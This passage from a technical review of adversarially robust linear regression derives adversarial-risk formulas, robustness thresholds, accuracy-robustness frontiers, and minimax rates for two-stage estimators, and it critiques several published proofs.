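It remains to square this and average over x. The variable x'(β − β*) is normal, with mean square ‖β − β*‖²_Σ and mean absolute value c‖β − β*‖_Σ. Here c = √(2/π) ≈ 0.798 is the mean absolute value of a standard normal variable. The adversarial risk against the noiseless response is therefore

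R₀(β) = ‖β − β*‖²_Σ + 2cδ‖β − β*‖_Σ‖β‖∗ + δ²‖β‖²∗.

Xing and colleagues give this formula for ℓ2 attacks, and Scetbon and Dohmatob give it for any norm in *Robust Linear Regression* (2023). The first term is the clean error, the expected squared error without noise or an attack. It is zero at β*, while the last term is zero at the zero vector, so robustness requires a compromise between the two.

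The formula can be written as a² + 2cab + b², where a = ‖β − β*‖_Σ and b = δ‖β‖∗. Scetbon and Dohmatob replace this with the simpler (a + b)², which is larger by a factor of at most 2/(1 + c) ≈ 1.112, reached when a = b. Minimising a + b therefore gives a predictor whose adversarial risk is at most about 11% above the lowest possible.

R₀ is convex for the same reason as the training criterion. Scetbon and Dohmatob describe R₀ as non-convex, but the reason applies to every norm. Checking small moves away from β* is therefore enough to determine whether β* is optimal.

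### Three regimes under ℓ2 attacks

Take Σ = I, so that the inputs are uncorrelated with variance one, and let ‖β*‖₂ = 1. Among all vectors of a given length, the one closest to β* points in the same direction. The best predictor is therefore tβ* for some t between 0 and 1, and its risk is

R₀ = (1 − t)² + 2cδt(1 − t) + δ²t².

This parabola has its minimum at t = (1 − cδ)/(1 − 2cδ + δ²), unless that value lies outside the interval from 0 to 1. Xing and colleagues find three regimes:

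- For δ ≤ c ≈ 0.80, the best predictor is β* itself.
- For δ between c and 1/c ≈ 1.25, it is a shrunken copy of β*.
- For δ ≥ 1/c, it is the zero vector.

| δ | Best t | Clean error at best t | Adversarial risk at best t | Adversarial risk of β* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 1.21 |
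| 1.2 | 0.08 | 0.84 | 0.997 | 1.44 |
| 1.3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.69 |

At δ = 0.5, the attack still increases the error of β*, but no other linear predictor has lower adversarial risk, so accuracy and robustness do not conflict. Once shrinkage starts, the gain in robustness is small relative to the loss in accuracy. At δ = 1, the robust predictor loses a quarter of the signal's variance, and its adversarial risk is only a tenth lower than that of β*.

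In high dimensions, these radii are small relative to the length of the input, which is about √p for p uncorrelated coordinates. With p = 10,000 the length is about 100, so an attack of 0.8% of that length reaches the first threshold. At 1.3%, no linear predictor does better than always predicting zero.

The first threshold exists because R₀ has a kink at β*. Moving from β* to β* − v creates a clean error, which the attacker can enlarge. This raises the middle term of the formula by about 2cδ‖β*‖∗‖v‖_Σ, an amount proportional to the size of v. If the move lowers the dual norm by m, the last term falls by about 2δ²‖β*‖∗m. So β* stays optimal as long as δm ≤ c‖v‖_Σ for every small v.

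For ℓ2 attacks and a general Σ, this gives the threshold of Xing and colleagues,

δ₁ = c‖β*‖₂ / √(β*'Σ⁻¹β*),

and they show that the zero vector becomes optimal at

δ₂ = √(β*'Σ²β*) / (c√(β*'Σβ*)).

Between the two, the best predictor is (Σ + λI)⁻¹Σβ*, which ridge regression (least squares with a squared ℓ2 penalty λ‖β‖²₂) would return with unlimited data. The value of λ depends on δ, Σ and β*.

Unequal variances can make the first threshold much lower. Suppose two uncorrelated inputs have standard deviations 1 and 0.1 and equal coefficients. Shrinkage then starts at δ ≈ 0.11 instead of 0.80, but the zero vector still becomes optimal only at about 1.25. An attack of length 0.11 can move the second input by more than its standard deviation, and shrinking that input's coefficient reduces accuracy only slightly. Ridge regression automatically shrinks the coefficients of low-variance inputs more,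 because it multiplies the coefficient of an uncorrelated input with variance τ² by τ²/(τ² + λ).

Scetbon and Dohmatob show that ordinary training can come close to this optimum if it stops early. They run gradient descent on the clean error, starting from zero. The path ends at β*, but it first passes through vectors with about the same adversarial risk as ridge solutions. For any ℓ2 radius, some point on the path has an adversarial risk at most 1.69 times the minimum, and for Σ = I some point attains the minimum. This result assumes unlimited data.

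Early stopping can fail badly when the attacker can move some inputs much further than others. In one counterexample, two uncorrelated inputs have variance one, β* = (1/√m, 1), and the attacker can move the first input by up to δ√m and the second by up to δ/√m. Dropping the first coefficient gives a clean error of only 1/m and lets the attacker change the prediction by at most δ/√m, so the best adversarial risk goes to zero as m grows. Gradient descent shrinks both coefficients by the same factor because the variances are equal, and its risk does not go to zero at any stopping time.

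### Sparse coefficients under ℓ∞ attacks

The same reasoning gives thresholds for ℓ∞ attacks, calculated here from the formula for R₀ with Σ = I and s nonzero coefficients in β*.

The dual norm is now the ℓ1 norm. A move v of given Euclidean length lowers it fastest when it reduces the s nonzero coefficients by equal amounts and leaves the zeros alone, and the ℓ1 norm then falls by √s‖v‖₂. So β* remains optimal exactly as long as

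δ ≤ c/√s.

Neither the number of irrelevant inputs nor the size of the coefficients matters here. The irrelevant inputs do not help the attacker because their coefficients in β* are zero.

Moving the jth coefficient a small distance h from zero toward β*ⱼ reduces the squared distance to β* by about 2h|β*ⱼ| and increases the middle term of the formula by 2cδh‖β*‖₂. The zero vector is therefore optimal once δ ≥ maxⱼ|β*ⱼ| / (c‖β*‖₂).

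If β* has eight equal nonzero coefficients and an ℓ2 norm of one, each coefficient is about 0.354. By symmetry, the best predictor is again tβ*, and its ℓ1 norm is √8·t. The risk is the same parabola as before, with δ√8 in place of δ. Shrinkage starts at δ = 0.80/√8 ≈ 0.28, reaches halfway (t = 0.5) at δ ≈ 0.35, and makes the zero vector optimal at δ = 1.25/√8 ≈ 0.44.

With 25 equal coefficients the window runs from 0.16 to 0.25. In the earlier example with 25 unit coefficients and δ = 0.3, always predicting zero is therefore the best possible choice, and not merely better than β*. (A training radius that shrinks like √(log p / n), as in the fast-rate theorem for adversarial training, drops below c/√s once n exceeds about 1.6 s log p.)

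When the coefficients differ in size, the lower threshold remains c/√s but the upper one can be much higher, up to 1.25 if a single coefficient dominates. Between the thresholds, the best predictor shrinks every nonzero coefficient towards zero by the same amount and sets any smaller than this amount to zero. This operation, soft thresholding, gives the vector closest to β* among those with a given ℓ1 norm. Scetbon and Dohmatob prove that the minimiser of their approximate risk has this form for any diagonal Σ, with larger reductions for inputs with lower variance.

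Models with many small coefficients are particularly vulnerable to ℓ∞ attacks. *Robust Linear Regression* (Dohmatob and Scetbon, 2023), a second paper by the same pair with the same main title, illustrates this with the coefficients β*ₖ = 1/k and Σ = I. If p = 10,000 and δ = 0.1, the ℓ1 norm of β* is 9.8, so its adversarial risk is 0.96 against the noiseless response. Keeping only the first 20 coefficients lowers the adversarial risk to 0.30 and gives a clean error of 0.05, about 3% of the signal's variance of 1.64. Multiplying β* by a constant below one does not lower the adversarial risk in this case.

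Dohmatob and Scetbon prove that the gap grows with p. For a radius of order 1/log p and little noise, the adversarial risk of β* stays bounded away from zero while the best achievable risk goes to zero. This attack is small compared with the inputs, whose largest coordinate is typically of order √(log p).

### Whether the attacker knows the noise

So far the predictions have been compared with x'β*. Adversarial risk as defined at the start of the report compares them with the observed response y, which includes noise. Write

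E(β) = σ² + ‖β − β*‖²_Σ

for the ordinary risk. If the noise is Gaussian, the residual y − x'β is normal with variance E(β), and the derivation above gives

R(β) = E(β) + 2cδ√E(β)·‖β‖∗ + δ²‖β‖²∗.

Javanmard and colleagues use this version for ℓ2 attacks, and Dohmatob and Scetbon use it for general norms. The two versions look alike, but with R there is no longer a region where β* is optimal.

To see this, shrink β* by a small fraction u. The ordinary risk rises by u²‖β*‖²_Σ, which is negligible for small u, while the dual norm falls in proportion to u. At u = 0 the derivative of R is

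−2cδσ‖β*‖∗ − 2δ²‖β*‖²∗,

which is negative for every δ > 0. Some shrinkage is thus always better than none. The noise has removed the kink that protected β*. Without noise, the first small error in β gives the attacker something to enlarge. With noise, the residual already has a typical size of σ, and a small extra error hardly changes it.

How far the optimum moves depends on σ. For an ℓ2 attack with δ = 0.1, Σ = I and ‖β*‖₂ = 1, the best predictor shrinks β* by 8% when σ = 1 and by 1% when σ = 0.1. As σ goes to zero, the thresholds for R₀ apply again.

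Noise also lowers the radius at which the zero vector becomes optimal. When σ = 1, the eight-coefficient window changes from 0.28–0.44 to 0–0.31.

The two definitions correspond to attackers with different knowledge. To maximise the squared error against y, the attacker must know the sign of y − x'β, which depends on the noise in that observation. If the attacker instead knows β* but must choose Δ before the response is realised, the noise is independent of the attack and the cross term averages to zero. The expected squared error against y is then σ² + R₀(β), which has the same minimiser as R₀.

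In *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, Peng and Yang (2025) assume that the attacker cannot see y, and they call this assumption sensible. They note that much of the deep-learning literature assumes an attacker who knows the true output. That may be harmless in image classification, where the correct label is usually obvious from the picture, but in a regression with noisy responses it gives the attacker information that nobody has when the prediction is made.

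The table compares three predictors under an ℓ2 attack with δ = 0.5, Σ = I, and σ = ‖β*‖₂ = 1. All risks include the noise variance.

| Coefficients | No attack | Attacker does not know y | Attacker knows y |
|---|---|---|---|
| β* | 1.00 | 1.25 | 2.05 |
| 0.517β* | 1.23 | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

If the attacker does not know y, β* is the best linear predictor and robustness requires no loss of accuracy. If the attacker knows y, β* is slightly worse than always predicting zero, and the best choice cuts the coefficients almost in half. The findings of Xing and colleagues and of Javanmard and colleagues on whether accuracy and robustness conflict are compatible because they concern different questions.

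Adversarial training makes the pessimistic assumption that the attacker sees the noise in each training response, because its criterion uses the residuals yᵢ − xᵢ'β. In the example, training at δ = 0.5 with unlimited data would lead to 0.517β*. Against an attacker of the same strength who does not know y, this predictor has a risk of 1.50, although 1.25 is achievable. Someone who expects such an attacker would do better to train with a smaller radius than the attacker's.

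TRADES, a training method widely used for neural networks, adds to the ordinary loss the largest change that an attack can cause in the model's prediction. In a linear model with squared loss and equal weights, the sum is E(β) + δ²‖β‖²∗, which has no term multiplying the noise by the norm. Peng and Yang show that this quantity, minus the noise variance, is within constant factors of the adversarial risk against the noiseless response. In the example, minimizing it would shrink β* by 20% rather than 48%.

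### The frontier between ordinary and adversarial risk

Javanmard and colleagues ask which combinations of ordinary risk E(β) and adversarial risk R(β) are possible as the coefficient vector β varies. The frontier consists of the pairs (E(β), R(β)) for which neither risk can fall without the other rising. Since both risks are convex in β, minimising a weighted sum of them over all choices of weights traces the frontier. For ℓ2 attacks and Σ = I, every solution is β* scaled toward zero.

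They plot the frontier for the same values as in the last table, after rescaling by p. The formula gives the following points:

| Shrinkage of β* | Ordinary risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 10% | 1.01 | 1.93 |
| 20% | 1.04 | 1.85 |
| 30% | 1.09 | 1.80 |
| 48% | 1.23 | 1.76 |

Both risks rise when shrinkage exceeds 48%. Shrinking by 10% raises the ordinary risk by 1% and lowers the adversarial risk by almost 6%, but going from 30% to 48% adds 13% to the ordinary risk and takes only 2% off the adversarial risk. Minimising the adversarial risk alone is therefore hard to justify if most inputs will be unperturbed.

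No training algorithm that returns a linear predictor can get below this curve, however much data or computing power it uses. The limit does not cover nonlinear predictors.

Dohmatob and Scetbon extend the analysis to any norm and any covariance matrix, at the price of unspecified constant factors. They look for the lowest adversarial risk among predictors whose clean error is at most a fraction ε² of the signal's variance ‖β*‖²_Σ. Up to constants, the answer is always a minimiser of

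‖β − β*‖²_Σ + λ‖β‖²∗.

If accuracy does not matter, λ = δ² is the right choice. If the resulting clean error exceeds the allowance, one lowers λ until it fits. Raising the allowance above the clean error at λ = δ² does not improve robustness further, and Dohmatob and Scetbon call this the free-lunch regime. Because of its constants, the theorem cannot locate thresholds such as c/√s, but it can identify when accurate predictors are worse by orders of magnitude.

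One such case is an ℓ2 attack when the variance of the inputs is concentrated in a few directions. Suppose the k-th largest eigenvalue of Σ is of order k^(−a), with a > 1, and the squared coefficient of β* along its eigenvector is of order k^(−b).

- If b > 1, the length of β* stays bounded as p grows. The adversarial risk of β* is of order σ² + δ², which is also the order of the minimum.
- If b < 1, the length of β* grows without limit, yet most of the signal still comes from the first few directions. Cutting off the rest costs little accuracy and removes most of what the attacker can exploit, so β* is far from optimal. The boundary case b = 1 behaves in the same way, but the length grows only logarithmically.

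Their simulations with p = 10,000 fit ordinary least squares to samples of increasing size. As the estimates approached β*, their adversarial risk approached that of β*, which was close to the lowest possible for b > 1 but far above it for b ≤ 1. When b ≤ 1, more data therefore made the predictor accurate without making it robust.

### Adversarial training when n and p grow in proportion

The frontier shows what is possible with full knowledge of the distribution. Javanmard and colleagues also calculate exactly how close adversarial training gets to it with limited data, for ℓ2 attacks and uncorrelated Gaussian inputs, as n and p go to infinity with a fixed ratio n/p.

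By the formula for R, both risks of the estimate β̂ depend on only two quantities, its distance from β* and its length. The proof finds the limits of these two numbers in three steps:

1. **Rewriting.** The training criterion becomes a min-max problem in which the random matrix X appears only in a product u'Xz, where z is the rescaled estimation error and u is an auxiliary vector with n entries.
2. **Replacing the matrix.** The convex Gaussian min-max theorem, an extension of an inequality due to Gordon, allows one to replace u'Xz by ‖z‖₂g'u + ‖u‖₂h'z. Here g and h are independent Gaussian vectors, so np random numbers have given way to n + p.
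3. **Reducing to scalars.** Optimising over the directions of the vectors leaves a deterministic problem in five numbers. Its solution gives the limiting distance and length.

The predictions closely match simulations with p = 1,000. For a fixed attack at test time, varying the training radius traces a curve of attainable risks. This curve lies above the frontier and moves towards it as n/p, the number of observations per coefficient, increases. In the limit of large n/p, every point on the frontier corresponds to some training radius, so adversarial training performs as well as the best linear predictor.

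When n is smaller than p, adversarial training with a small or moderate radius lowers the ordinary risk, most of all when n is close to p. With ten observations per coefficient, the benefit has almost vanished, and increasing the radius soon raises the risk. One explanation is that training shrinks the coefficients, which reduces the influence of the noise but introduces bias. With little data, the noise is the greater problem, especially when n is close to p, where least squares is very sensitive to it. With plenty of data, the noise already has little influence, so shrinking the coefficients mainly adds bias.

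Without adversarial training, the ordinary risk peaks sharply at p/n = 1 and falls again as p/n increases, a pattern known as double descent. Javanmard and colleagues find that the peak persists under adversarial training but moves to larger p/n as the radius grows.

Beyond the peak, ordinary risk can fall while robustness worsens. Ribeiro and Schön study the shortest coefficient vector that fits the training data exactly, a common choice when p exceeds n. In their experiments, adding features kept lowering this model's ordinary risk, to below the best value attained with p < n, but kept raising its risk under ℓ∞ attacks. Adding features did not make the model more vulnerable to ℓ2 attacks.

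These exact results do not apply directly to the rate s log p / n, because Javanmard and colleagues let ‖β*‖²₂ and σ² grow in proportion to p, and with n/p fixed the error per coefficient does not go to zero. Sparsity also makes no difference to the results, because uncorrelated Gaussian inputs and ℓ2 attacks look the same after any rotation. Only the length of β* matters, and an estimator built on the ℓ2 norm cannot use the zeros in β*.

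### Exact dynamics of stochastic gradient descent

Javanmard and colleagues describe the exact minimiser of the training criterion, while Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, follows training by stochastic gradient descent. Each step draws a new observation, applies the worst ℓ2 attack to it and adjusts the coefficients slightly to reduce the resulting error. When there are many coefficients, the random path of the risk stays close to the solution of a system of ordinary differential equations.

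The average step has a simple form. Let q = ‖β‖₂/√E(β), the length of the coefficients relative to the typical residual. Half the gradient of the adversarial risk is

(1 + cδq)·½∇E(β) + (δ² + cδ/q)·β.

This is the gradient for ridge regression, multiplied by 1 + cδq, with the penalty

λ = (δ² + cδ/q) / (1 + cδq).

So adversarial training under ℓ2 attacks acts like ridge regression whose step size and penalty change during training. When the residuals are large compared with the coefficients, q is small and the penalty is strong. As the fit improves, q rises and the penalty weakens.

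The expression for λ also explains the difference between the two definitions of risk. Without noise, the residual goes to zero as β approaches β*, so q grows without limit and λ vanishes, which is why β* can remain optimal under a weak attack. With noise, E(β) is at least σ², so q is at most ‖β‖₂/σ and the penalty never vanishes.

Sabelli shows that no constant step size guarantees steady progress towards the robust optimum. In ordinary least squares without noise, every residual vanishes at the solution, so the steps shrink to zero. Under attack, the worst-case errors remain positive at the optimum, so each new observation pushes the coefficients away from it. The step size therefore has to decrease as the coefficients approach the optimum.

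If q converges under a constant step size, training converges to a ridge solution whose penalty satisfies a fixed-point equation. Sabelli assumes that q converges and supports the assumption with simulations. In the noiseless case with Σ = I, letting the step size go to zero recovers the thresholds √(2/π) and √(π/2) of Xing and colleagues. With a positive step size, neither the clean error nor the length of the coefficient vector reaches zero. Training therefore does not reach β* even when the attack is weak enough for β* to be optimal, so some of the accuracy lost in practice comes from the algorithm rather than the attack.

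## Minimax rates for the robust optimum and two-stage estimators, 2020 to 2025

The thresholds and frontiers above assume that the analyst knows β* and the input covariance matrix Σ. In practice, the analyst must estimate the robust optimum β_δ from data. This is the coefficient vector with the lowest adversarial risk at attack radius δ. Risk is measured by R₀, which compares predictions with the noiseless response x'β*. For ℓ2 attacks, β_δ is β* up to the threshold δ₁, (Σ + λI)⁻¹Σβ* between δ₁ and δ₂, and zero from δ₂ onwards, so it depends on Σ as well as on β*.

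### Knowing the true coefficients is not enough

In an example with one input of standard deviation τ, true coefficient β* = 1, noiseless responses and δ = 1, one observation is enough to determine β* exactly. But the robust coefficient depends on τ: it is 0.37 if τ = 0.95, 0.50 if τ = 1 and 0.62 if τ = 1.05. With 200 observations, τ can be estimated only to within about 5%, so even an analyst who knows β* cannot tell which of these values is best. The squared error in estimating the robust coefficient falls like 1/n but is not zero for any finite n.

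Xing and colleagues prove lower bounds that contain this effect. They consider the smallest worst-case value of E‖β̂ − β_δ‖₂² that any estimator can guarantee. The estimator may use the data and δ, and the worst case runs over δ, over Σ with eigenvalues between two positive constants, and over β* with Euclidean length at most B. The noise must not be large relative to the signal. Without sparsity, and with p somewhat smaller than n, the bound is of order

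pσ²/n + pB²/n.

The first term is the usual error from estimating p coefficients from noisy responses. The second comes from not knowing Σ and does not depend on the noise. The proof for the second term works for any nonzero β*, even one with a single nonzero entry. The vector Σβ* generally has p nonzero entries however sparse β* is, and each has a squared sampling error of order 1/n. Sparsity of β* alone therefore doesn't reduce the error to order s log p / n, although it does when the target is β* itself.

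For their sparse model, Xing and colleagues also restrict Σ. The inputs have an order, like markers along a chromosome, and distant inputs are nearly uncorrelated. For every input and every k, the absolute covariances with inputs more than k places away must sum to at most a constant times k^(−α). The stated lower bound is then the larger of

sσ²(1 + log(p/s))/n and B²n^(−2α/(2α+1)).

The first is the classical minimax bound for sparse regression. The exponent in the second comes from estimating a covariance matrix of this kind. If one keeps the sample covariances within k places of the diagonal and sets the rest to zero, the kept entries contribute a squared error of order k/n, and the discarded ones contribute up to k^(−2α). These two errors balance at k = n^(1/(2α+1)), which gives the stated rate.

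With n = p = 10,000, ten coefficients equal to one, and σ = α = 1, the two terms are 0.008 and 0.022, ignoring constants. The covariance would then account for the larger term.

The published proof does not establish the second rate, though. It compares the identity matrix with a matrix I + D, where D has entries of size a in the first k places of its first row and column, and zeros elsewhere. With a chosen so that ka² = 1/n, no test can reliably distinguish the two matrices from n observations. For β* = (1, 0, …, 0), the proof evaluates β*'Dβ* as (2k − 1)a, the sum of all entries of D, but the correct value is a, because this β* selects only the top-left entry. After the correction, switching matrices moves β_δ by a squared distance of order 1/n, and the proof supports only B²/n. Xing and colleagues cite Assouad's lemma, which can compare many matrices at once, and an argument of that kind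 might recover the stated rate.

Their qualitative conclusion still holds after the correction. In ordinary regression without noise, some estimators recover a sparse β* exactly, so the minimax error is zero. The minimax error for the robust optimum stays positive even without noise because Σ remains uncertain.

Both bounds take the worst case over δ as well, so neither describes an attack of a fixed size. In the proof for the sparse case, the noise term comes from δ = 0, while the covariance term requires a δ between δ₁ and δ₂. When δ is clearly below δ₁, the problem is ordinary sparse regression, and when δ is clearly above δ₂, a method that detects this returns the zero vector and makes no error.

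### Estimate first, then correct

Xing and colleagues estimate the robust optimum in two stages:

1. **Standard estimates.** Compute a Lasso estimate β̂₀ of β*, and an estimate Σ̂ of the covariance matrix that exploits its decay away from the diagonal.
2. **Robust correction.** Return (Σ̂ + λ̂I)⁻¹Σ̂β̂₀, with λ̂ chosen for the attack radius δ.

To find λ̂, write β(λ) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Σβ* and A = ‖β(λ)‖₂ / ‖β(λ) − β*‖_Σ. Between the thresholds, the optimal λ solves

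λ(1 + cδA) = δ² + cδ/A,

with c = √(2/π) as before. The estimator solves the same equation with β̂₀ and Σ̂ in place of the unknown quantities, so the second stage is a search over one number. A change in the expected attack requires only a new second stage.

Their consistency theorem holds for any consistent first stage. Uniformly over δ, the excess of the estimator's adversarial risk over the minimum is at most of order

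‖β*‖₂‖β̂₀ − β*‖₂ + ‖β*‖₂²√‖Σ̂ − Σ‖,

where ‖Σ̂ − Σ‖ is the largest factor by which Σ̂ − Σ can stretch a vector. With least squares and the sample covariance, p log n / n has to go to zero. With the two sparse estimates p may exceed n, provided s log p / n goes to zero for a fixed noise level.

For the squared distance to β_δ, they give an upper bound of order

sσ² log p / n + v²n^(−2α/(2α+1)),

where v² is the variance of the response. They call the estimator minimax optimal when s is small enough compared with p that log p and log(p/s) have the same order. The noise terms do match. The covariance terms match the stated lower bound, but not the B²/n that its proof supports, so it remains unproved that the slower covariance rate is unavoidable.

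The upper bound also omits a covariance error of order v² log p / n from an earlier example in the same paper. The omission matters only if the signal's variance exceeds the noise variance by more than a factor of order s, because otherwise the noise term is at least as large as the omitted error.

Inputs observed without responses help here because they provide information about Σ. With n₁ extra inputs, n + n₁ replaces n in the covariance term, and the noise term does not change. The extra inputs do not help in ordinary sparse regression with a good design, where the error comes from noise in the responses.

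### What the simulations show

In the main simulation, n = 200, p = 300, σ = 1, and β* has ten nonzero coefficients and length one. The table gives average adversarial risks under ℓ2 attacks.

| δ | Best possible | Lasso, Σ known | Lasso, Σ estimated | Least squares, Σ estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 2.35 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 1.14 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.37 | 1.47 | 1.50 |
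| 3 | 1.61 | 1.64 | 1.69 | 1.70 |

Always predicting zero has a risk of 1.89. The Lasso first stage helps most against weak attacks. It hardly matters against strong ones, because the second stage then shrinks every estimate so much. This experiment does not test the sparse theorem, because every pair of inputs has the same covariance regardless of distance.

A separate experiment fixes β* at its true value, sets δ = 2 and varies only the covariance estimate. When the true covariances decay with distance, the estimator that exploits the decay reduces the excess risk from 0.085 with the sample covariance matrix to 0.049. When they don't decay, it raises the excess risk from 2.06 to 4.88, above the 4.00 from using β* without any correction. Even when p > n, the sample covariance matrix can therefore give a lower risk than an estimator that makes a wrong assumption about Σ.

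With few inputs, an estimator can have a small squared error for β_δ but a much larger excess adversarial risk. In one design with p = 10, n = 1,000 and σ = 1, a two-stage estimator that starts with least squares has risk 0.35 at δ = 0.5, against 0.26 for the robust optimum, although the squared error of its first stage is only about p/n = 0.01. Because R₀ has a kink at β*, an estimation error of size e adds about 2cδ‖β*‖₂e to the risk, which is about 0.08 here. Below the first threshold, the excess adversarial risk therefore falls like 1/√n, while the squared distance to β_δ falls like 1/n. Between the thresholds, R₀ is smooth at its minimum, and at δ = 1 the excess risk in the same design is only 0.02.

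Xing and colleagues also ran ordinary adversarial training on these problems. It did worse than the two-stage estimator as the noise grew, which is expected because adversarial training guards against an attacker who sees the noise.

### Why the ℓ2 optimum is not sparse

Even if β̂₀ has exact zeros, the ridge-type correction usually makes them nonzero. For example, if two inputs have variance one and correlation 0.5, β* = (1, 0), and the attack radius is about 1, then the optimal λ is 1 and the robust optimum is (0.47, 0.13). The second input has no effect of its own, but because it is correlated with the first, moving weight onto it preserves part of the prediction while keeping the coefficient vector short. If the inputs are uncorrelated, the correction only rescales each coefficient, so the zeros stay.

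A user who wants to know which inputs matter should therefore read the first-stage estimate, not the robust one.

### One criterion for every attack norm

Scetbon and Dohmatob extend the two-stage idea to any attack norm. Their second stage minimises

‖β − β̂₀‖_Σ̂ + δ‖β‖∗,

which is the estimated version of the square root of the proxy (‖β − β*‖_Σ + δ‖β‖∗)². The bound of about 11% on the cost of using this proxy has a short proof. With a = ‖β − β*‖_Σ and b = δ‖β‖∗ as before,

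R₀(β) = (a + b)² − 2(1 − c)ab.

The product ab lies between 0 and (a + b)²/4, so R₀ lies between ((1 + c)/2)(a + b)² and (a + b)². The risk of the proxy's minimiser is therefore at most 2/(1 + c) ≈ 1.1124 times the lowest possible risk.

No smaller constant would work. For ℓ2 attacks with Σ = I and ‖β*‖₂ = 1, the proxy at tβ* is (1 − t + δt)². Its minimiser jumps from β* for δ < 1 to the zero vector for δ > 1, skipping the shrunken vectors in between. At δ = 1, β* and the zero vector both have a true risk of 1, while β*/2 has a risk of 0.899, so the ratio of the two risks is 1.1124.

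For ℓ∞ attacks the criterion has a familiar form. If Σ̂ is the sample covariance X'X/n, it equals

‖Xβ̂₀ − Xβ‖/√n + δ‖β‖₁.

This is the square-root Lasso with the responses replaced by the fitted values Xβ̂₀ and the penalty level replaced by the attack radius. It can set coefficients exactly to zero, which the ridge-type correction generally cannot. Scetbon and Dohmatob give an iterative algorithm for general norms and a faster soft-thresholding algorithm for ℓ∞ attacks on uncorrelated inputs.

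The error analysis of the two-stage estimator compares the true criterion F(β) = ‖β − β*‖_Σ + δ‖β‖∗ with the estimated one. The term δ‖β‖∗ is the same in both and cancels when they are subtracted, so the argument works for every norm. The remaining difference is at most of order e₁ + ‖β*‖_Σ e₂, where e₁ = ‖β̂₀ − β*‖₂ and e₂ = ‖Σ̂ − Σ‖. The value of F at the two-stage estimate therefore exceeds its minimum by at most this order.

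Their theorem states that the adversarial risk is at most 1.1124 times the minimum plus a term of order e₁² + e₂². The proof supports only a weaker bound, with an additional error of first order in e₁ and e₂. It bounds F, but the proxy is F², and squaring F_min + e leaves a cross term 2F_min·e. The cross term is not just an artefact of the proof, because the kink at β* produced an error of the same kind in the simulations of Xing and colleagues.

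For sparse β*, Scetbon and Dohmatob suggest using the square-root Lasso as the first stage, with a penalty of order √(log(2p/s)/n). The user needs to know s but not σ. The error e₁ then has the minimax order σ√(s log(ep/s)/n), where e in the logarithm is Euler's number. If Σ is known, the theorem as stated adds a term of order σ²s log(ep/s)/n to the risk, but its proof supports a term of order F_min·σ√(s log(ep/s)/n) instead. For p = n = 10,000, s = 10 and σ = 1, the first expression is 0.008 and the second is 0.089·F_min.

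### When early stopping is enough

Early-stopped gradient descent needs no second stage. A comparison with ridge regression shows that its risk under ℓ2 attacks is at most 1.69 times the minimum risk.

In a direction where Σ has eigenvalue ℓ, gradient descent with small steps recovers a share 1 − exp(−tℓ) of the true coefficient by time t, while ridge regression with λ = 1/t recovers tℓ/(1 + tℓ). Gradient descent never misses a larger share than ridge, so its clean error is no larger. The share it recovers is at most 1.2985 times that of ridge, so its estimate β, whose length determines the attacker's effect, is longer by at most the same factor. Since some ridge solution is the robust optimum, stopping gradient descent at t = 1/λ for that solution's λ gives a robust error at most 1.2985² ≈ 1.69 times the optimum.

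When Σ = I, gradient descent passes only through multiples of β*. Under ℓ∞ attacks, how close the best of these comes to the minimum risk depends on how the nonzero coefficients vary in size. Let h = ‖β*‖₁/(√s‖β*‖₂), which is one if all nonzero coefficients have the same absolute value and smaller otherwise. A sufficient condition proved by Scetbon and Dohmatob implies that the risk at the best stopping point is at most 1.1124/h² times the minimum. Gradient descent with early stopping is therefore close to optimal when the nonzero coefficients have similar absolute values.

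Gradient descent does poorly when there are a few large coefficients and very many small ones. In the counterexample, √p coefficients are slightly above one and all the others equal 1/(p^(1/4) log p), which is also the attack radius. A robust predictor should drop the small coefficients and keep the large ones, but gradient descent shrinks them all in proportion. Its risk relative to the optimum grows like (log p)². This growth is slow, and the ratio estimated from the proxy is only about 1.1 for p = 10,000 and 2.7 for p = 1,000,000.

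Rescaling the inputs before training can help, because it makes gradient descent learn some coefficients faster than others. With uncorrelated inputs, there is a rescaling that brings the risk within a factor of 1.1124 of the minimum for any ℓq attack with q ≥ 1. But the rescaling in the proof depends on the optimal vector, so the proof gives no practical way to find one. Scetbon and Dohmatob propose the two-stage estimator for this reason.

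### The comparison with nonparametric regression

Peng and Yang ask how an attack changes the minimax rate when the regression function need not be linear. Their unknown function f has d inputs in the unit cube and smoothness m. For m ≤ 1, this means that f changes by at most a constant times the m-th power of the distance between two points. For larger m, it has correspondingly many well-behaved derivatives. They show that the minimax squared adversarial risk is of order

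δ^(2 min(m, 1)) + n^(−2m/(2m+d)).

The first term is the squared amount by which f can change when the attacker moves the input, and the second is the standard rate without an attack. An attack affects the rate only above a critical radius, which is n^(−1/(2m+d)) for m ≤ 1 and n^(−m/(2m+d)) for m > 1. With m = d = 2, the critical radius falls from about 0.1 at n = 1,000 to about 0.01 at n = 1,000,000, so smaller attacks become the main source of error as n grows.

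This rate has no counterpart to the covariance term of Xing and colleagues, because Peng and Yang measure total adversarial risk instead of distance to the robust optimum. The same accounting is possible in the linear model. For ℓ2 attacks with Σ = I, δ ≤ c and s-sparse β* of length at most B, the minimax risk is of order

δ²B² + σ²s log(p/s)/n.

The lower bound holds because β* is the robust optimum at these radii and adversarial risk is never below clean error. The upper bound follows from (a + b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b² and a good sparse estimate of β*. An ordinary sparse estimator therefore achieves the optimal risk up to a constant. The covariance matters only when the goal is to find the best predictor rather than one whose risk has the right order.

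The geometry of the attack also matters less in Peng and Yang's setting. Their rate depends on the attack only through its size δ, provided the attacker can shift inputs along at least one fixed direction. Because they hold the input dimension d fixed, switching between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets changes δ by at most a constant factor of √d. In a linear model with thousands of inputs, that factor can determine whether any useful predictor exists.

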